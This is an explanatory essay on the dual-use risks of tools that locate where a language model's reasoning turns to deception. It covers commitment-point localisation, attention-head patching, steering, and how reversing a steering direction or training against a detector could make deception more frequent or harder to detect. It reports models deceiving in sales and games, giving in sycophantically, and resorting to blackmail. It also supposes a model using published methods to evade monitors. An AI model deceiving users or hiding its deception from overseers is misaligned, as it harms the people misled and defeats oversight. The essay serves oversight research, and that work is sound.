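# Dual-use risks of tools that locate deception in AI reasoning, and the use of oversight framing to limit them

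## How researchers find the point where a model's reasoning turns to deception

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes mislead people when a task rewards it. For example, a model playing a car seller may not mention a fault, or one playing a card game may misstate its hand. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and since 2025 researchers have built tools that search this reasoning for the sentence at which a deceptive ending becomes likely. The tools are meant for oversight, since someone who knows where deception begins can watch for it there and perhaps stop it. The same knowledge might also help someone who wants a model to deceive more often or less visibly. How serious that risk is depends a good deal on what the tools can find.

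A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one partly at random, so the same question can lead to different answers on different runs. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer or act, and researchers call this text a reasoning trace or chain of thought.

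As a model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that carry the information it has extracted from the text so far. Attention heads move information between places in the text. Each head gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much that token contributes to the processing of the current one. A small model has roughly a thousand heads. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property, such as whether the model is about to lie. Patching replaces some activations with those from another run to test what the replaced activations cause, and steering adds a fixed direction to the activations while the model writes.

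### Restarting a trace from the middle

The idea behind the deception tools comes from work on mathematics problems. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) took ten problems that a reasoning model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. They cut its reasoning traces at every sentence and had the model finish the solution 100 times from each cut. Then they compared the answers the model reached after a given sentence with those it reached when it wrote a sentence with a different meaning instead. The sentences with the largest effect, which they named thought anchors, mostly set out a plan or returned to an earlier step. Calculations had less effect, apparently because they often follow from a plan the model has already adopted.

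In May 2026, Merrill and Srivastava applied the same approach to deception in *The Point of No Return*, calling it counterfactual localisation. They begin with a step they call deception mining, in which they place a model in a situation where it could gain by deceiving and run it several times. If some runs end honestly and others deceptively, they keep one of each. Both traces start from the same situation, so the situation itself can't explain why only one ended in a lie.

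Next they split the trace into sentences. For each sentence $k$ that they examine, they fix the text up to and including that sentence, have the model write $M = 50$ fresh continuations, and count how many end in a deceptive act. The share is the deception rate at that sentence:

$$\hat{p}(k) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[\text{continuation } j \text{ ends deceptively}]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The effect of a sentence is the change in the rate from the sentence before:

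$$\Delta_k = \hat{p}(k) - \hat{p}(k-1)$$

Where $\Delta_k$ exceeds 0.3, the sentence is a deceptive commitment point; where it falls below −0.3, an honest one. (Merrill and Srivastava write "commitment juncture".)

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a model plays the seller of a used truck with an oil leak, and its trace contains these four sentences in a row.

| Sentence in the trace (invented) | Deceptive continuations out of 50 | Deception rate | Change |
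|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer is asking about oil under the engine. | 6 | 0.12 | |
| The leak is real and a repair would be expensive. | 7 | 0.14 | +0.02 |
| The sale matters more, so I'll keep to the truck's good points. | 29 | 0.58 | +0.44 |
| A friendly tone would help here. | 30 | 0.60 | +0.02 |

The third sentence is the commitment point because holding it fixed changes what the model goes on to do, although the sentence itself contains no false statement. Even after the fourth sentence, 20 of the 50 continuations end honestly. "Commitment" is therefore a strong word for a large shift in the odds, and the title's "point of no return" is stronger still.

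The threshold is 0.3 because chance alone rarely produces a change that large. Each rate is estimated from fifty samples, so its standard error is at most $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 50} \approx 0.071$, which occurs when the true rate is one half. The standard error of the difference between two such estimates is then $\sqrt{0.071^2 + 0.071^2} \approx 0.10$, so a change of 0.3 is about three standard errors. The search examines a dozen or more places in each trace, which gives chance more opportunities, but a rough calculation suggests that noise would create a false commitment point in only one or two traces out of a hundred.

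Merrill and Srivastava also checked the figure of 50 directly. For 100 short traces from one model and one game they drew 100 continuations at every sentence, and then looked at how well smaller samples reproduced the result. With 50 continuations, the estimate fell within 0.10 of the larger sample's at 96.0% of sentences, and the large jumps turned up within one sentence of the right place in 94.4% of cases. With 10 continuations that second figure was 74.0%. (The 50 came out of the same 100, which flatters the agreement a little.)

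Sampling at every sentence of every trace would take too much computation, so the search tests only some of them. It first uses binary search to look for the earliest sentence at which the deception rate exceeds one half, testing the middle of the trace and then the middle of whichever half seems to contain that sentence. It then finds the two neighbouring tested sentences with the largest rise in the rate between them, tests a sentence halfway between the two, and repeats this eight times. This gives a deception rate for 14 or 15 sentences per trace, out of an average of 43 to 70. Binary search is only sure to find the earliest sentence above one half if the rate stays above one half from then on. If the rate rises and falls, the search could miss an earlier jump.

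The rate before sentence $k$ is an average over everything the model might write next, including sentence $k$ itself. A large $\Delta_k$ therefore marks a place where the model could easily have written something else and where the outcome depended on which sentence it sampled. If a plan to deceive was already inevitable, the sentence that states it has a $\Delta_k$ near zero.

### The five settings and what counts as deceptive

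Human judges are bad at labelling deception, so Merrill and Srivastava built five settings in which a program can label it. In Bluff, a card game, a player lays cards face down and announces their rank. The play is deceptive if any card has a different rank. In Maze Guide, a guide who sees the whole map advises an explorer who sees only the nearby squares. The guide earns money for every instruction, and recommending a move off the shortest route is deceptive. In Investment Advisor, one product pays the adviser the highest commission but gives the client the lowest expected return and the highest volatility. Recommending that product is deceptive. In Car Sales, the seller has a private list of defects and either discloses or conceals the one the buyer asks about. At the end of Offer Negotiation, a job candidate can accept an offer, reject it, or reject it while falsely claiming to have a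 better one elsewhere.

The price of mechanical labels is that they record acts and not intentions. A guide that misjudges the route gets the same label as a guide that lies about it, as Merrill and Srivastava concede. (The guide's instructions do list the shortest moves, so honest mistakes are less likely than they might seem, though a small model can still make them.)

The claim that nobody prompts the models to deceive also arguably needs qualifying. The prompts don't instruct the models to deceive, but they do instruct them to close the sale or maximise commissions, and in Car Sales and Offer Negotiation the list of permitted actions includes the deceptive one. These traces show models settling on a deception that the designers had already given them as an option. It is an open question whether a model would settle in the same way on a deception it thought up unaided.

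The four models are small and have public weights. Three are versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason like its R1 model. The fourth is OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 30 to 100 times as many as each of the four.

Merrill and Srivastava collected 2,500 deceptive and 2,500 honest traces for each model in each setting. The resulting dataset has 100,000 traces and about 1.46 million sentences, each with a deception rate, and other researchers may use it only for safety and interpretability work. The sampling took 24 graphics processors about six weeks and generated about 91.5 billion tokens. Anyone trying to repeat it would face a discrepancy in the sampling temperature, which governs how random the model's choices are and is listed as 0.7 in the main text but 0.5 in an appendix.

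### How often commitment points occur, and how late

Many deceptive traces contain no commitment point. In three of the four models most of them don't.

| Model | Deceptive traces with a deceptive commitment point | Average position of the first one | Honest traces with an honest commitment point |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% of the way through | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% |
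| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% |

In the other traces, the rate climbs in smaller steps or starts high. About two thirds of the changes larger than 0.1 are between 0.1 and 0.2. The share of deceptive traces with a commitment point depends as much on the setting as on the model. It is 81.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen in Maze Guide, but only 2.0% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen in Offer Negotiation.

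Four models are too few to establish a trend with size, although the deceptive column in the table falls and the honest column rises as the models get larger. The share of traces with a commitment point may reflect a model's starting odds of deceiving as much as how abruptly it commits. The deception rate has to rise to 1 in a trace that ends deceptively and fall to 0 in one that ends honestly. If a model deceives most of the time in some situation, its deceptive traces start near 1 and have little room for a jump of 0.3, while its honest traces have a long way to fall. GPT-OSS-20B as an investment adviser looks like a case of this, with commitment points in 2.2% of its deceptive traces and 78.6% of its honest ones.

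If the turn to deception comes on average 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning trace, an overseer could in principle keep the earlier part, discard the sentence where the deception begins, and let the model continue from there.

Other kinds of bad behaviour begin at different points in the trace. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń, 2026) looked for the sentences at which a model gives in to a user who suggests a wrong answer to a science question. The study sampled 20 continuations per sentence and required a change of 0.50, which is again about three standard errors for the smaller sample. In R1-Distill Llama-8B, one of the four models in the deception study, these sentences clustered between 5% and 15% of the way through the trace, whereas deceptive commitment in the same model came at 58% on average. They were also more common despite the stricter threshold, with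 at least one in 87% of the traces where the model gave in. A monitor that checks only the last third of a trace would therefore miss most of the sycophancy, though it would catch much of the deception.

### Whether people can see the turn

Merrill and Srivastava paid crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to test whether the commitment points help human readers recognise deception. Each of two tests used 100 examples and five workers per example. In the first, workers read a snippet of a trace and predicted what the model would do. When the snippet stopped just before the commitment point, the majority verdict was "deceptive" for 26.1% of examples and "unclear" for the other 73.9%. When it included the commitment sentence, the share judged "deceptive" rose to 78.7%. This shows that the sentence makes deception easier to recognise, but because all the examples ended in deception, the test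 doesn't measure how often readers would mistake an honest trace for a deceptive one.

In the second test, workers saw a whole trace and marked the earliest sentence where the decision became clear. In 34.2% of responses, they found no such sentence. Among the rest, excluding ties and "unclear" verdicts, the majority choice matched the computed commitment point in 96.8% of cases. Individual workers agreed with the computed sentence less often, between 63.0% and 88.4% of the time depending on the model.

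In *Think Before You Lie*, a Google DeepMind study, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models moral dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's work, and recorded whether each model recommended honesty or deception. They then asked a second model to predict the recommendation from the reasoning trace alone, cut just before the sentence that revealed the decision. After nearly 1,000 words of deliberation, the second model identified about 97% of the traces that ended in an honest recommendation but about 53% of those that ended in a deceptive one, which is close to chance. Despite the apparent contradiction, this fits fairly well with the crowd workers' results, because they did best when they could read the sentence that revealed the decision. Before the turn, the text often reads like a balanced survey of the options and gives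 little warning.

The DeepMind results also suggest that models commit less firmly to deception than to honesty. When Yuan and colleagues reworded the dilemma, sampled the answer again or added random noise to the activations, deceptive recommendations became honest much more often than honest ones became deceptive. The models also became more honest the longer they reasoned.

### Predicting commitment from inside the model

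Generating fifty continuations per sentence is far too slow for monitoring a model in use. A faster detector would have to recognise a commitment point as it happens, from a single run, and work in situations it wasn't trained on. To test whether this is possible, Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on four of their settings and tested them on the fifth.

The researchers scored the classifiers by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen commitment point a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary sentence. Guessing yields 0.5, and perfect separation yields 1.

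Classifiers that used only the words of the trace did little or no better than guessing, with a best score of 0.544. The vocabulary of commitment changes with the setting, from commissions and risk in one to lying and cards in another, so a word list from four settings helps little in the fifth. Classifiers using the model's final-layer activations did better, scoring 0.645 to 0.714. Those using features computed from the attention heads scored 0.641 to 0.729, and combining the two raised the top score to 0.755. The useful attention features measured how attention is split between the current sentence and earlier text, and how that balance shifts from one sentence to the next. Measures of how narrowly attention concentrates were less useful. In one Bluff trace that Merrill and Srivastava examined closely, attention at the commitment point moved towards the sentence just before it, as if the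 decision relied on the argument the model had just finished.

That something carries over from card games to job negotiations is the most interesting result in the study. It is some way from a working alarm. Commitment points make up a small minority of sentences, and at an AUROC of about 0.73 a detector set to catch half of them would raise many false alarms for every true one. With only one setting to learn from, the attention features dropped to between 0.618 and 0.688. (The attention heads also offered a means of intervention, since patching and steering selected heads made deception less likely.)

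Duszenko and colleagues report higher numbers for sycophancy. Their probes distinguished sentences that commit the model to the user's wrong answer from sentences that commit it to the right one with 74% to 85% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on the two kinds of sentence. This test was easier because the probes were trained and tested on the same type of conversation and only had to tell two kinds of pivotal sentence apart, not pick them out from ordinary sentences.

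### When the written reasoning and the internal decision part ways

All of this work treats the reasoning trace as the place where the model decides to deceive, but there are reasons to doubt that the trace describes that decision accurately.

The reasons a model states may have little effect on its decision. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled traces from scenarios in which models resort to blackmail, using four models that ranged from 32 billion parameters to the full-size R1. When a trace contained striking sentences about the model's own survival, one to four rounds of resampling were enough to keep the idea from returning, and the blackmail decision hardly changed without it. Sentences that formed a plan had more effect and were harder to remove, because the model tended to write the same thing again a few sentences later. A reader who goes by the most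 alarming sentence in a trace can therefore easily pick one that had little effect on the decision.

Several studies from 2026 find that a model's activations settle on an answer before the text reveals it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes on the activations of R1 and a 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model. On easy recall questions, the probes could predict the final answer almost from the start, long before another model could infer it from the text. On hard science questions, the answer became predictable from the activations and the text at about the same time, which suggests that the model was using the written reasoning to reach its answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared internal and written answers step by step in nine models and found that their timing matched on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0%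 of the mismatches, the internal answer had already settled, but the model kept writing what looked like deliberation.

Models also commit abruptly to answers when deception isn't involved. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced models to answer after each sentence of their reasoning on mathematics, logic and science problems. Confidence in the eventual answer typically rose in a single step, and later steps barely changed it. For GPT-OSS-20B, this happened between 43% and 68% of the way through its reasoning, a range that includes the 57% average for the point where it commits to deception. For a Google model, it happened between 13% and 23% of the way through. Late commitment may therefore depend more on the model than on whether it is being deceptive.

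In some cases a model seems to decide before it begins its reasoning trace. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model would call an external tool, such as a search function. A probe predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.9 before the model had written any reasoning. When they steered the activations towards the other choice, the model often switched and then wrote reasoning to support the new choice. By July 2026, *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a study of early answers in an open model, treated it as established that activations encode answers before the reasoning begins.

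That generalisation is probably too broad. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies a different kind of decision, reports that probes did no better than a text-only baseline through the first three quarters of the trace, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68, then reached 0.976 at the very end. Duszenko and colleagues likewise found little sign of sycophancy in the activations before the reasoning started. How early a decision can be detected in the activations seems to depend on the task. Apart from the sycophancy and blackmail work, these studies concern right answers and tool calls, which may be a poor guide to lies.

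The gap between a model's text and its internal state affects counterfactual localisation less than it affects someone simply reading the trace. The method measures how often the model deceives after a given stretch of text. The model recomputes its activations from that text on every run, so a decision already present in them raises the deception rate even if no sentence states it. However, deception mining keeps a situation only if some runs end honestly and others deceptively. If the situation alone makes the model deceive every time, there is no honest trace to pair with the deceptive one. The corpus therefore excludes the case, and detectors trained on it get no examples of this kind.

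## What dual use means here, and the argument for concern

Researchers call knowledge dual-use when it could help both a model's overseers and someone who wants the model to deceive. But they define the term in several ways, and some definitions don't cover a developer who makes deception worse by accident.

### From military goods to published research

The term "dual use" comes from arms control. The earliest use cited in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* dates from 1993 and concerns technologies that have legitimate applications but also help people build weapons of mass destruction. The European Union still defines dual-use goods, software and technology as those with both civilian and military applications. This definition fits deception research badly, since a sales chatbot that hides a car's faults does harm without any military use.

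*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* recounts how a 2004 National Research Council report for the US government shifted attention from dual-use goods to research itself, so that a published finding could also be dual-use. *One Study, Two Paths* gives a contentious example from 2005, a paper on how many people a toxin in the milk supply could kill, which its authors wrote to help protect the supply.

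The World Health Organization (WHO)'s *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) defines dual-use research as work that is meant to be beneficial but whose results someone could intentionally misuse to endanger people, animals, plants or the environment. A narrower category, dual-use research of concern, covers work that people could easily misapply "with no, or only minor, modification". The framework is for biologists, but WHO considers its principles applicable to other sciences.

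For language technology, the most careful definition comes from a survey. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, showed researchers and practitioners a draft that counted any task someone could intentionally use for a harmful purpose besides its main one. Of the 48 people who completed the survey, 56% agreed with the draft, but most found it too vague. The final version defines dual use as the malicious reuse of artefacts that their makers developed without harmful intent. It excludes harm that nobody intended, such as gender bias in machine translation, and work whose main use is already harmful. Respondents also rated how vulnerable their own tasks were to misuse, from 1 to 5. Interpretability, the study of how models work inside, averaged 3.0, against 4.3 for applications. (Some of these averages may rest on as few as three answers.)

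In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) propose four risk levels for deception research, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. They would assign a level by what the work could enable, regardless of the researcher's intent. They argue that harm doesn't require a malicious actor. It is enough that someone publishes a deceptive mechanism and no rules take account of where else it would work.

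The broad sense of "dual use" best suits tools that locate deception in AI reasoning. In this sense, knowledge or a tool is dual-use if it can serve both a beneficial and a harmful purpose. Who would use it, and with what intent, are separate questions.

A related term is "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables some agent to cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genome of a lethal virus, or a general idea that a capable reader can work out alone. A list of the attention heads involved in one model's deception would be data, and the practice of restarting a trace from each sentence would be an idea. Even drawing attention to something already public can add to the danger, because it shows an adversary which of many options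 to explore. Bostrom catalogues the harms but doesn't weigh them against the benefits of knowing.

### Risks that are not dual use

A finding can speed up AI progress in general. The work on thought anchors, for instance, might help someone train models that reason better about everything, and more capable models bring their own dangers. But nobody in that case would be using the finding for a harmful purpose, and a rule against deceptive uses wouldn't slow that progress.

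People can also misuse a released model. A fraudster can use a public model to write false invoices without knowing about commitment points. The four models that Merrill and Srivastava studied were already public under permissive licences, and the researchers released no modified versions, so any danger from the models themselves predates the paper. The relevant quantity is uplift, which is what a publication adds to what a would-be misuser could already do.

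False confidence is the risk people most often confuse with dual use. A detector that misses lies can do harm without being misused, because people trust the model when the detector raises no alarm. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), model features automatically labelled as deceptive failed tests of activation and steering, so the labels would have misled an overseer who relied on them. Bostrom's definition excludes such cases because the harmful belief is false. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also lists false confidence and malicious exploitation as separate risks.

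Other researchers group them together. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) lists three "dual-use concerns" in its impact statement, a passage on the work's possible effects on society. Two of these are false confidence and incomplete coverage. Only the third, that published methods could help someone train models whose deception is harder to detect, is dual use in the sense above. The difference matters because the remedies conflict. The remedy for false confidence is to publish more about how a detector fails, but that information would also help someone trying to evade it.

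### What "better" deception could mean

Deception could become more frequent, more convincing or harder to detect, and one kind of improvement doesn't imply the others.

Localisation is most directly relevant to how often a model deceives, which is what the deception rate measures. A model that deceives more often isn't necessarily better at deceiving. In the Car Sales setting, the label is the same whether or not the buyer is fooled.

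How convincing a lie is depends on the victim. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, distinguishes a system's incentive to deceive from the capabilities it needs to do so, which the survey lists as perception, planning and performance. Making a system deceive more often is closer to changing its incentive, whereas making its lies convincing requires capability. A corpus that labels acts without recording whether anyone believed them probably does little to improve that capability.

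Detection depends on the overseer, who may have evidence the victim lacks, such as the model's reasoning trace or activations. A probe can flag a lie that fools the victim, and it might miss a clumsy lie that the victim sees through. Lying more often can also conflict with avoiding detection, because each lie gives the overseer another chance to catch the model.

### Who might make deception worse

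One concern is a malicious developer who controls a model and wants it to deceive. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censorship, calls these methods "purpose-agnostic" because whoever chooses the values determines what the resulting system does. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes a similar point about catastrophic risks, arguing that techniques for finely controlling a model's behaviour also give that control to people with bad aims.

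A careless developer who wants an honest model might run a deception detector during training and penalise the model whenever the detector flags deception. The model may stop deceiving, or it may learn to deceive in ways the detector misses, and the detector's readings look the same either way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review, notes that lie detectors struggle with models trained to evade them. The developer could produce such a model by accident.

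The third party is a model that has access to the published method, either through its training data or by looking it up on the web. If it had some reason to deceive, it might use the method to avoid writing the sentence that overseers watch for, in which it settles on a lie. It couldn't patch its own attention heads, since a model in ordinary use can't edit its activations.

It isn't clear that a model can reuse anything maliciously, because malice requires intent. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing a false belief, and that whether models have intentions is highly controversial.

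| Party | Likeliest change in deception | Dual use, for Kaffee and colleagues? | Information hazard, for Bostrom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious developer | More frequent or harder to detect | Yes | Yes |
| Careless developer | Harder to detect | No, because the harm is unintended | Yes |
| Model that has read the method | Harder to detect | Unclear | Yes |

### The argument in four premises

Papers on deception usually give the worry a sentence or two. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

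1. Localisation finds something that causes deception, and not merely something that accompanies it.
2. Someone could use that knowledge to make deception more frequent, more convincing or harder to detect.
3. A person or system able and willing to do so would gain real uplift from the publication.
4. The expected harm is large enough, set against the benefit to oversight, to justify limits on publishing or releasing the work.

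Premise 1 matters because a cause gives people something to act on. If models merely happened to write longer sentences when they deceive, making them write longer sentences wouldn't make them lie. Williams and colleagues say mechanistic explanations are useful because someone who knows which parts produce a behaviour has a better idea of how to change it. Counterfactual localisation identifies causes in the text almost by construction, since it holds a sentence fixed and counts what follows. Patching experiments test the separate claim that particular attention heads cause deception.

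However, evasion doesn't depend on premise 1. If a detector relies on a signal that only correlates with deception, a model can stop showing that signal and keep lying. If the signal is a cause of deception, a model that stops showing it has more likely stopped deceiving, unless it has found another way to produce the same lie. Evidence for premise 1 therefore strengthens the worry about more frequent deception and somewhat weakens the worry about hidden deception.

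If premises 1 and 2 hold, they establish a hazard, which WHO defines as something with the potential to cause harm. Under WHO's definitions, a risk also takes into account likelihood and consequences. Premise 3 addresses likelihood, since it concerns what the publication adds for someone who could simply tell a model to lie.

For premise 4, the ethicists Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid offer a crude measure, which *Dual-use decision making* quotes: multiply the probability of a bad outcome by how bad it would be. What has to be weighed is the effect of a particular limit. If a limit lowers the probability of a harm $H$ by $\Delta p$, and costs oversight a benefit $\Delta B$, it is worth imposing only if

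$$\Delta p \times H > \Delta B$$

A paper can do far more good than harm and still contain a file worth withholding. A dangerous finding may not be worth restricting if misusers can easily get it elsewhere, because $\Delta p$ is then close to zero. Nobody has reliable numbers for any of these quantities. Even the life sciences have no international standard for analysing the risks and benefits of dual-use research, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026).

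Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, includes a threshold of this kind in the definition of a dual-use problem. A scientist faces such a problem only if the risk of bad use is high enough to make it unclear whether the work is permissible. By that test, localisation could be dual-use without posing a dual-use problem.

### Which premises the authors' reply addresses

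Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge the danger. They reply that they present their method as a form of oversight and restrict the corpus to safety and interpretability research. Oversight framing here means presenting, testing and releasing a method as a way to detect and suppress deception rather than produce it.

The reply does not weaken premise 1, because a sentence or an attention head has the same effect on a model whatever the authors say about it. It also does little to weaken premise 2, which is about what the knowledge makes possible.

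It has more force against premise 3. Authors who test only suppression don't supply a worked example of the opposite, and Bostrom observes that just showing that something is possible can help an imitator. Use restrictions may also deter a careless developer at a company that takes licences seriously, but they are much less likely to deter a fraudster, and they do nothing about a model that has read the paper.

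The reply also affects premise 4, because experiments on suppression add to the benefits. But good intentions can't determine whether the benefits outweigh the harms. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, explains the doctrine of double effect, under which an action with a foreseen bad effect may be permissible, but only if the agent does not intend that effect and the good effect outweighs it. Oversight framing is evidence that authors do not intend the bad effect. Starace and colleagues would give this framing no weight in setting a risk level.

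### Two hard cases

Some methods, such as patching and steering, work only for people who have a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Counterfactual localisation requires only the ability to restart a model from a chosen piece of text. A method can be dual-use even if most people can't use it, because none of the definitions mentions access. WHO's category of special concern depends on how much modification a harmful use would take, and changing the direction of an intervention may be a small modification.

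The need for weights is better understood as a point about premise 3. It rules out misuse by customers who reach the model only through a company's website and, in ordinary use, by the model itself. A malicious developer can still download an open model, but anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to lie, so the method may add little to what they could already do. The method is still dual-use, but fewer people could misuse it, and it would probably help each of them less.

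The other case is a detector that nobody has tried to reverse or evade. Merrill and Srivastava, for example, tested whether their classifiers for commitment points work in a new setting, but not whether a model could learn to evade them. Read literally, Kaffee and colleagues' definition doesn't apply here, because it describes an act of reuse and none has occurred, but WHO's does, because it requires only that someone *could* misuse the results.

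"Could" applies to almost anything. Kaffee and colleagues cite the philosopher David Resnik's warning that an overly broad definition makes the risks unmanageable. A sensible reading would require a plausible way for the detector to lead to worse deception. Training a model against the detector is one, so the untested detector counts as dual-use, but premise 2 remains unsettled for it. The lack of any attempt at such training is weak evidence of safety, especially since WHO notes that many researchers may not recognise when their work has dual-use potential. An attempt would provide better evidence, although a successful one would also show other people that evasion is possible.

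## Whether the same findings can make deception worse

People could use findings about where deception begins in ways that make a model more deceptive. Someone could reverse an intervention that suppresses deception, or train a model on honest and deceptive traces with the labels swapped. A developer could also train a model against a deception detector and end up with one that evades it. Researchers have made models more deceptive by reversing interventions and by training against detectors, but those experiments didn't use commitment points. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to train a model on localised deception data with the labels swapped.

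### Patching the heads behind a deceptive sentence

Merrill and Srivastava used patching on attention heads to test premise 1, that localisation finds causes. They took a trace up to the point just before a deceptive commitment sentence and sampled an honest continuation from there. While the model processed the original deceptive sentence, they replaced the outputs of certain heads with those the same heads had produced on the honest continuation. They then measured how likely the patched model was to write the deceptive sentence word for word. A 50% reduction means that the average token probability in the sentence halved.

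They ranked every head by its estimated effect on this measure. Using only the Bluff card game, they looked for a small group of top-ranked heads that at least halved the likelihood of the deceptive sentence. They then tested the same group in the other settings. The groups ranged from 8 to 128 heads.

The table shows the average reduction in those unseen settings. The last three columns are controls, in which Merrill and Srivastava disturbed the model in some other way.

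| Model | Share of heads patched | Honest activations, selected heads | Honest activations, random heads | Activations from unrelated deceptive traces | Added "deceptive" direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 4.1% | 52.8% | 12.6% | 18.7% | 10.8% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 0.8% | 30.7% | 3.1% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 3.3% | 48.2% | 11.4% | 20.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8.3% | 77.3% | 28.8% | 69.1% | 50.6% |

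In the three smaller models, putting honest activations into the selected heads had a much larger effect than any control, even though the heads were selected on a card game and tested on sales talk and job offers. The result for GPT-OSS-20B is less clear, because activations from unrelated deceptive traces had nearly as large an effect as honest ones. Most of the effect in that model probably comes from disturbing those heads, whichever activations are used.

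The result supports a fairly narrow version of premise 1. The selected heads help determine whether the model writes this deceptive sentence or something else. The replacement activations come from a different sentence, so some drop in the likelihood of the original is unsurprising. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that patching targets the commitment sentence, not what the model does afterward.

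Merrill and Srivastava's steering experiment does measure what the model goes on to do, but only for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. They averaged the selected heads' activations over honest sentences, subtracted the average over deceptive ones, and added the difference to those heads' activations while the model wrote. In each setting, they started from ten points after which the model usually deceived, and steered only the first 50 tokens. The deception rate fell in every setting, from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. They call this a lower bound on what stronger steering could do, because the model can commit to deception again once the steering stops. They may be right, but stronger steering can also damage the text, so a larger effect isn't guaranteed.

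### Why a direction has two signs

In symbols, steering along a direction $v$ changes the model's activations from $h$ to $h'$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \bar{h}_{\text{honest}} - \bar{h}_{\text{deceptive}}$$

The bars stand for averages over many sentences, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ moves the activations towards the honest average, and a negative one moves them towards the deceptive average. Anyone who has computed $v$ to suppress deception can therefore use the same vector to push the model towards deception by changing the sign of $\alpha$.

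Reversing the sign of the shift need not have an equal and opposite effect on behaviour. A model that already deceives nearly every time has little room to deceive more. A large shift in either direction can also push the activations outside the range in which the model works properly, so that it writes nonsense instead of honest answers or usable lies.

Merrill and Srivastava report no behavioural test of steering towards deception. The closest is the control in the last column of the table, where they took the average difference between deceptive and honest activations in unrelated traces and added it to the selected heads. The deceptive sentence became less likely in all four models, whereas one might expect it to become more likely if the addition simply made the model more deceptive.

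This result is weak evidence that reversed steering would fail, because it measures only the likelihood of one exact sentence. In the earlier example, the truck seller's commitment sentence was "The sale matters more, so I'll keep to the truck's good points." If the added direction made the model more likely to write "I just won't mention the leak" instead, the original sentence would become less likely and the control would record a reduction, even though the seller would be at least as deceptive as before.

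The original sentence also starts with an advantage. The model wrote it using its own undisturbed activations, so most disturbances will make it less likely. If $\ell(\alpha)$ is the log-likelihood of the sentence after a push of strength $\alpha$, then for moderate pushes

$$\ell(\alpha) \approx \ell(0) + a\alpha - b\alpha^2$$

where $a$ is the part of the effect that depends on the sign and $b > 0$ is the damage that any disturbance does. When $a$ is small compared with $b$, pushes in both directions lower the likelihood unless they are tiny. The measure is very sensitive as well: a 10% drop per token makes a 20-token sentence about eight times less likely. A fall of that size could accompany more deception, less deception or no change.

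To settle the question, someone would have to steer the model towards deception, let it continue, and count the deceptive acts. Other researchers have done this with directions they found by other means.

### Steering towards deception

Wang, Zhang and Sun's *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (June 2025) steered QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, in two kinds of situation, one of which used simple factual statements. The researchers recorded the model's activations on each statement with and without a threat that gave it a reason to lie. They then reduced the differences to a single direction using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most. For the test, they removed the threat and told the model that it could lie or be honest. It never lied without steering, but with steering it lied 40% of the time, and 8% of its answers broke the rules of the task.

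The other situation gave the model a professional role and some secret misconduct, and a user then asked a question that might expose it. A second model rated how deceptive the answers were. The average "liar score" was 0.70 without steering, 0.59 when the researchers steered towards honesty and 0.83 when they steered the other way. (Simply instructing the model to be honest brought the score down to 0.53, so for this purpose an instruction worked better than steering.)

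These are the clearest published results for a reasoning model steered in both directions, but they have two weaknesses. In the factual test, the steered model sometimes took permission to lie as a hint that the user wanted a lie, so steering may have changed how it interpreted its instructions more than it gave it a motive to mislead. The main results also compare steered runs only with unsteered ones, so they don't show how much effect steering in a random direction would have had.

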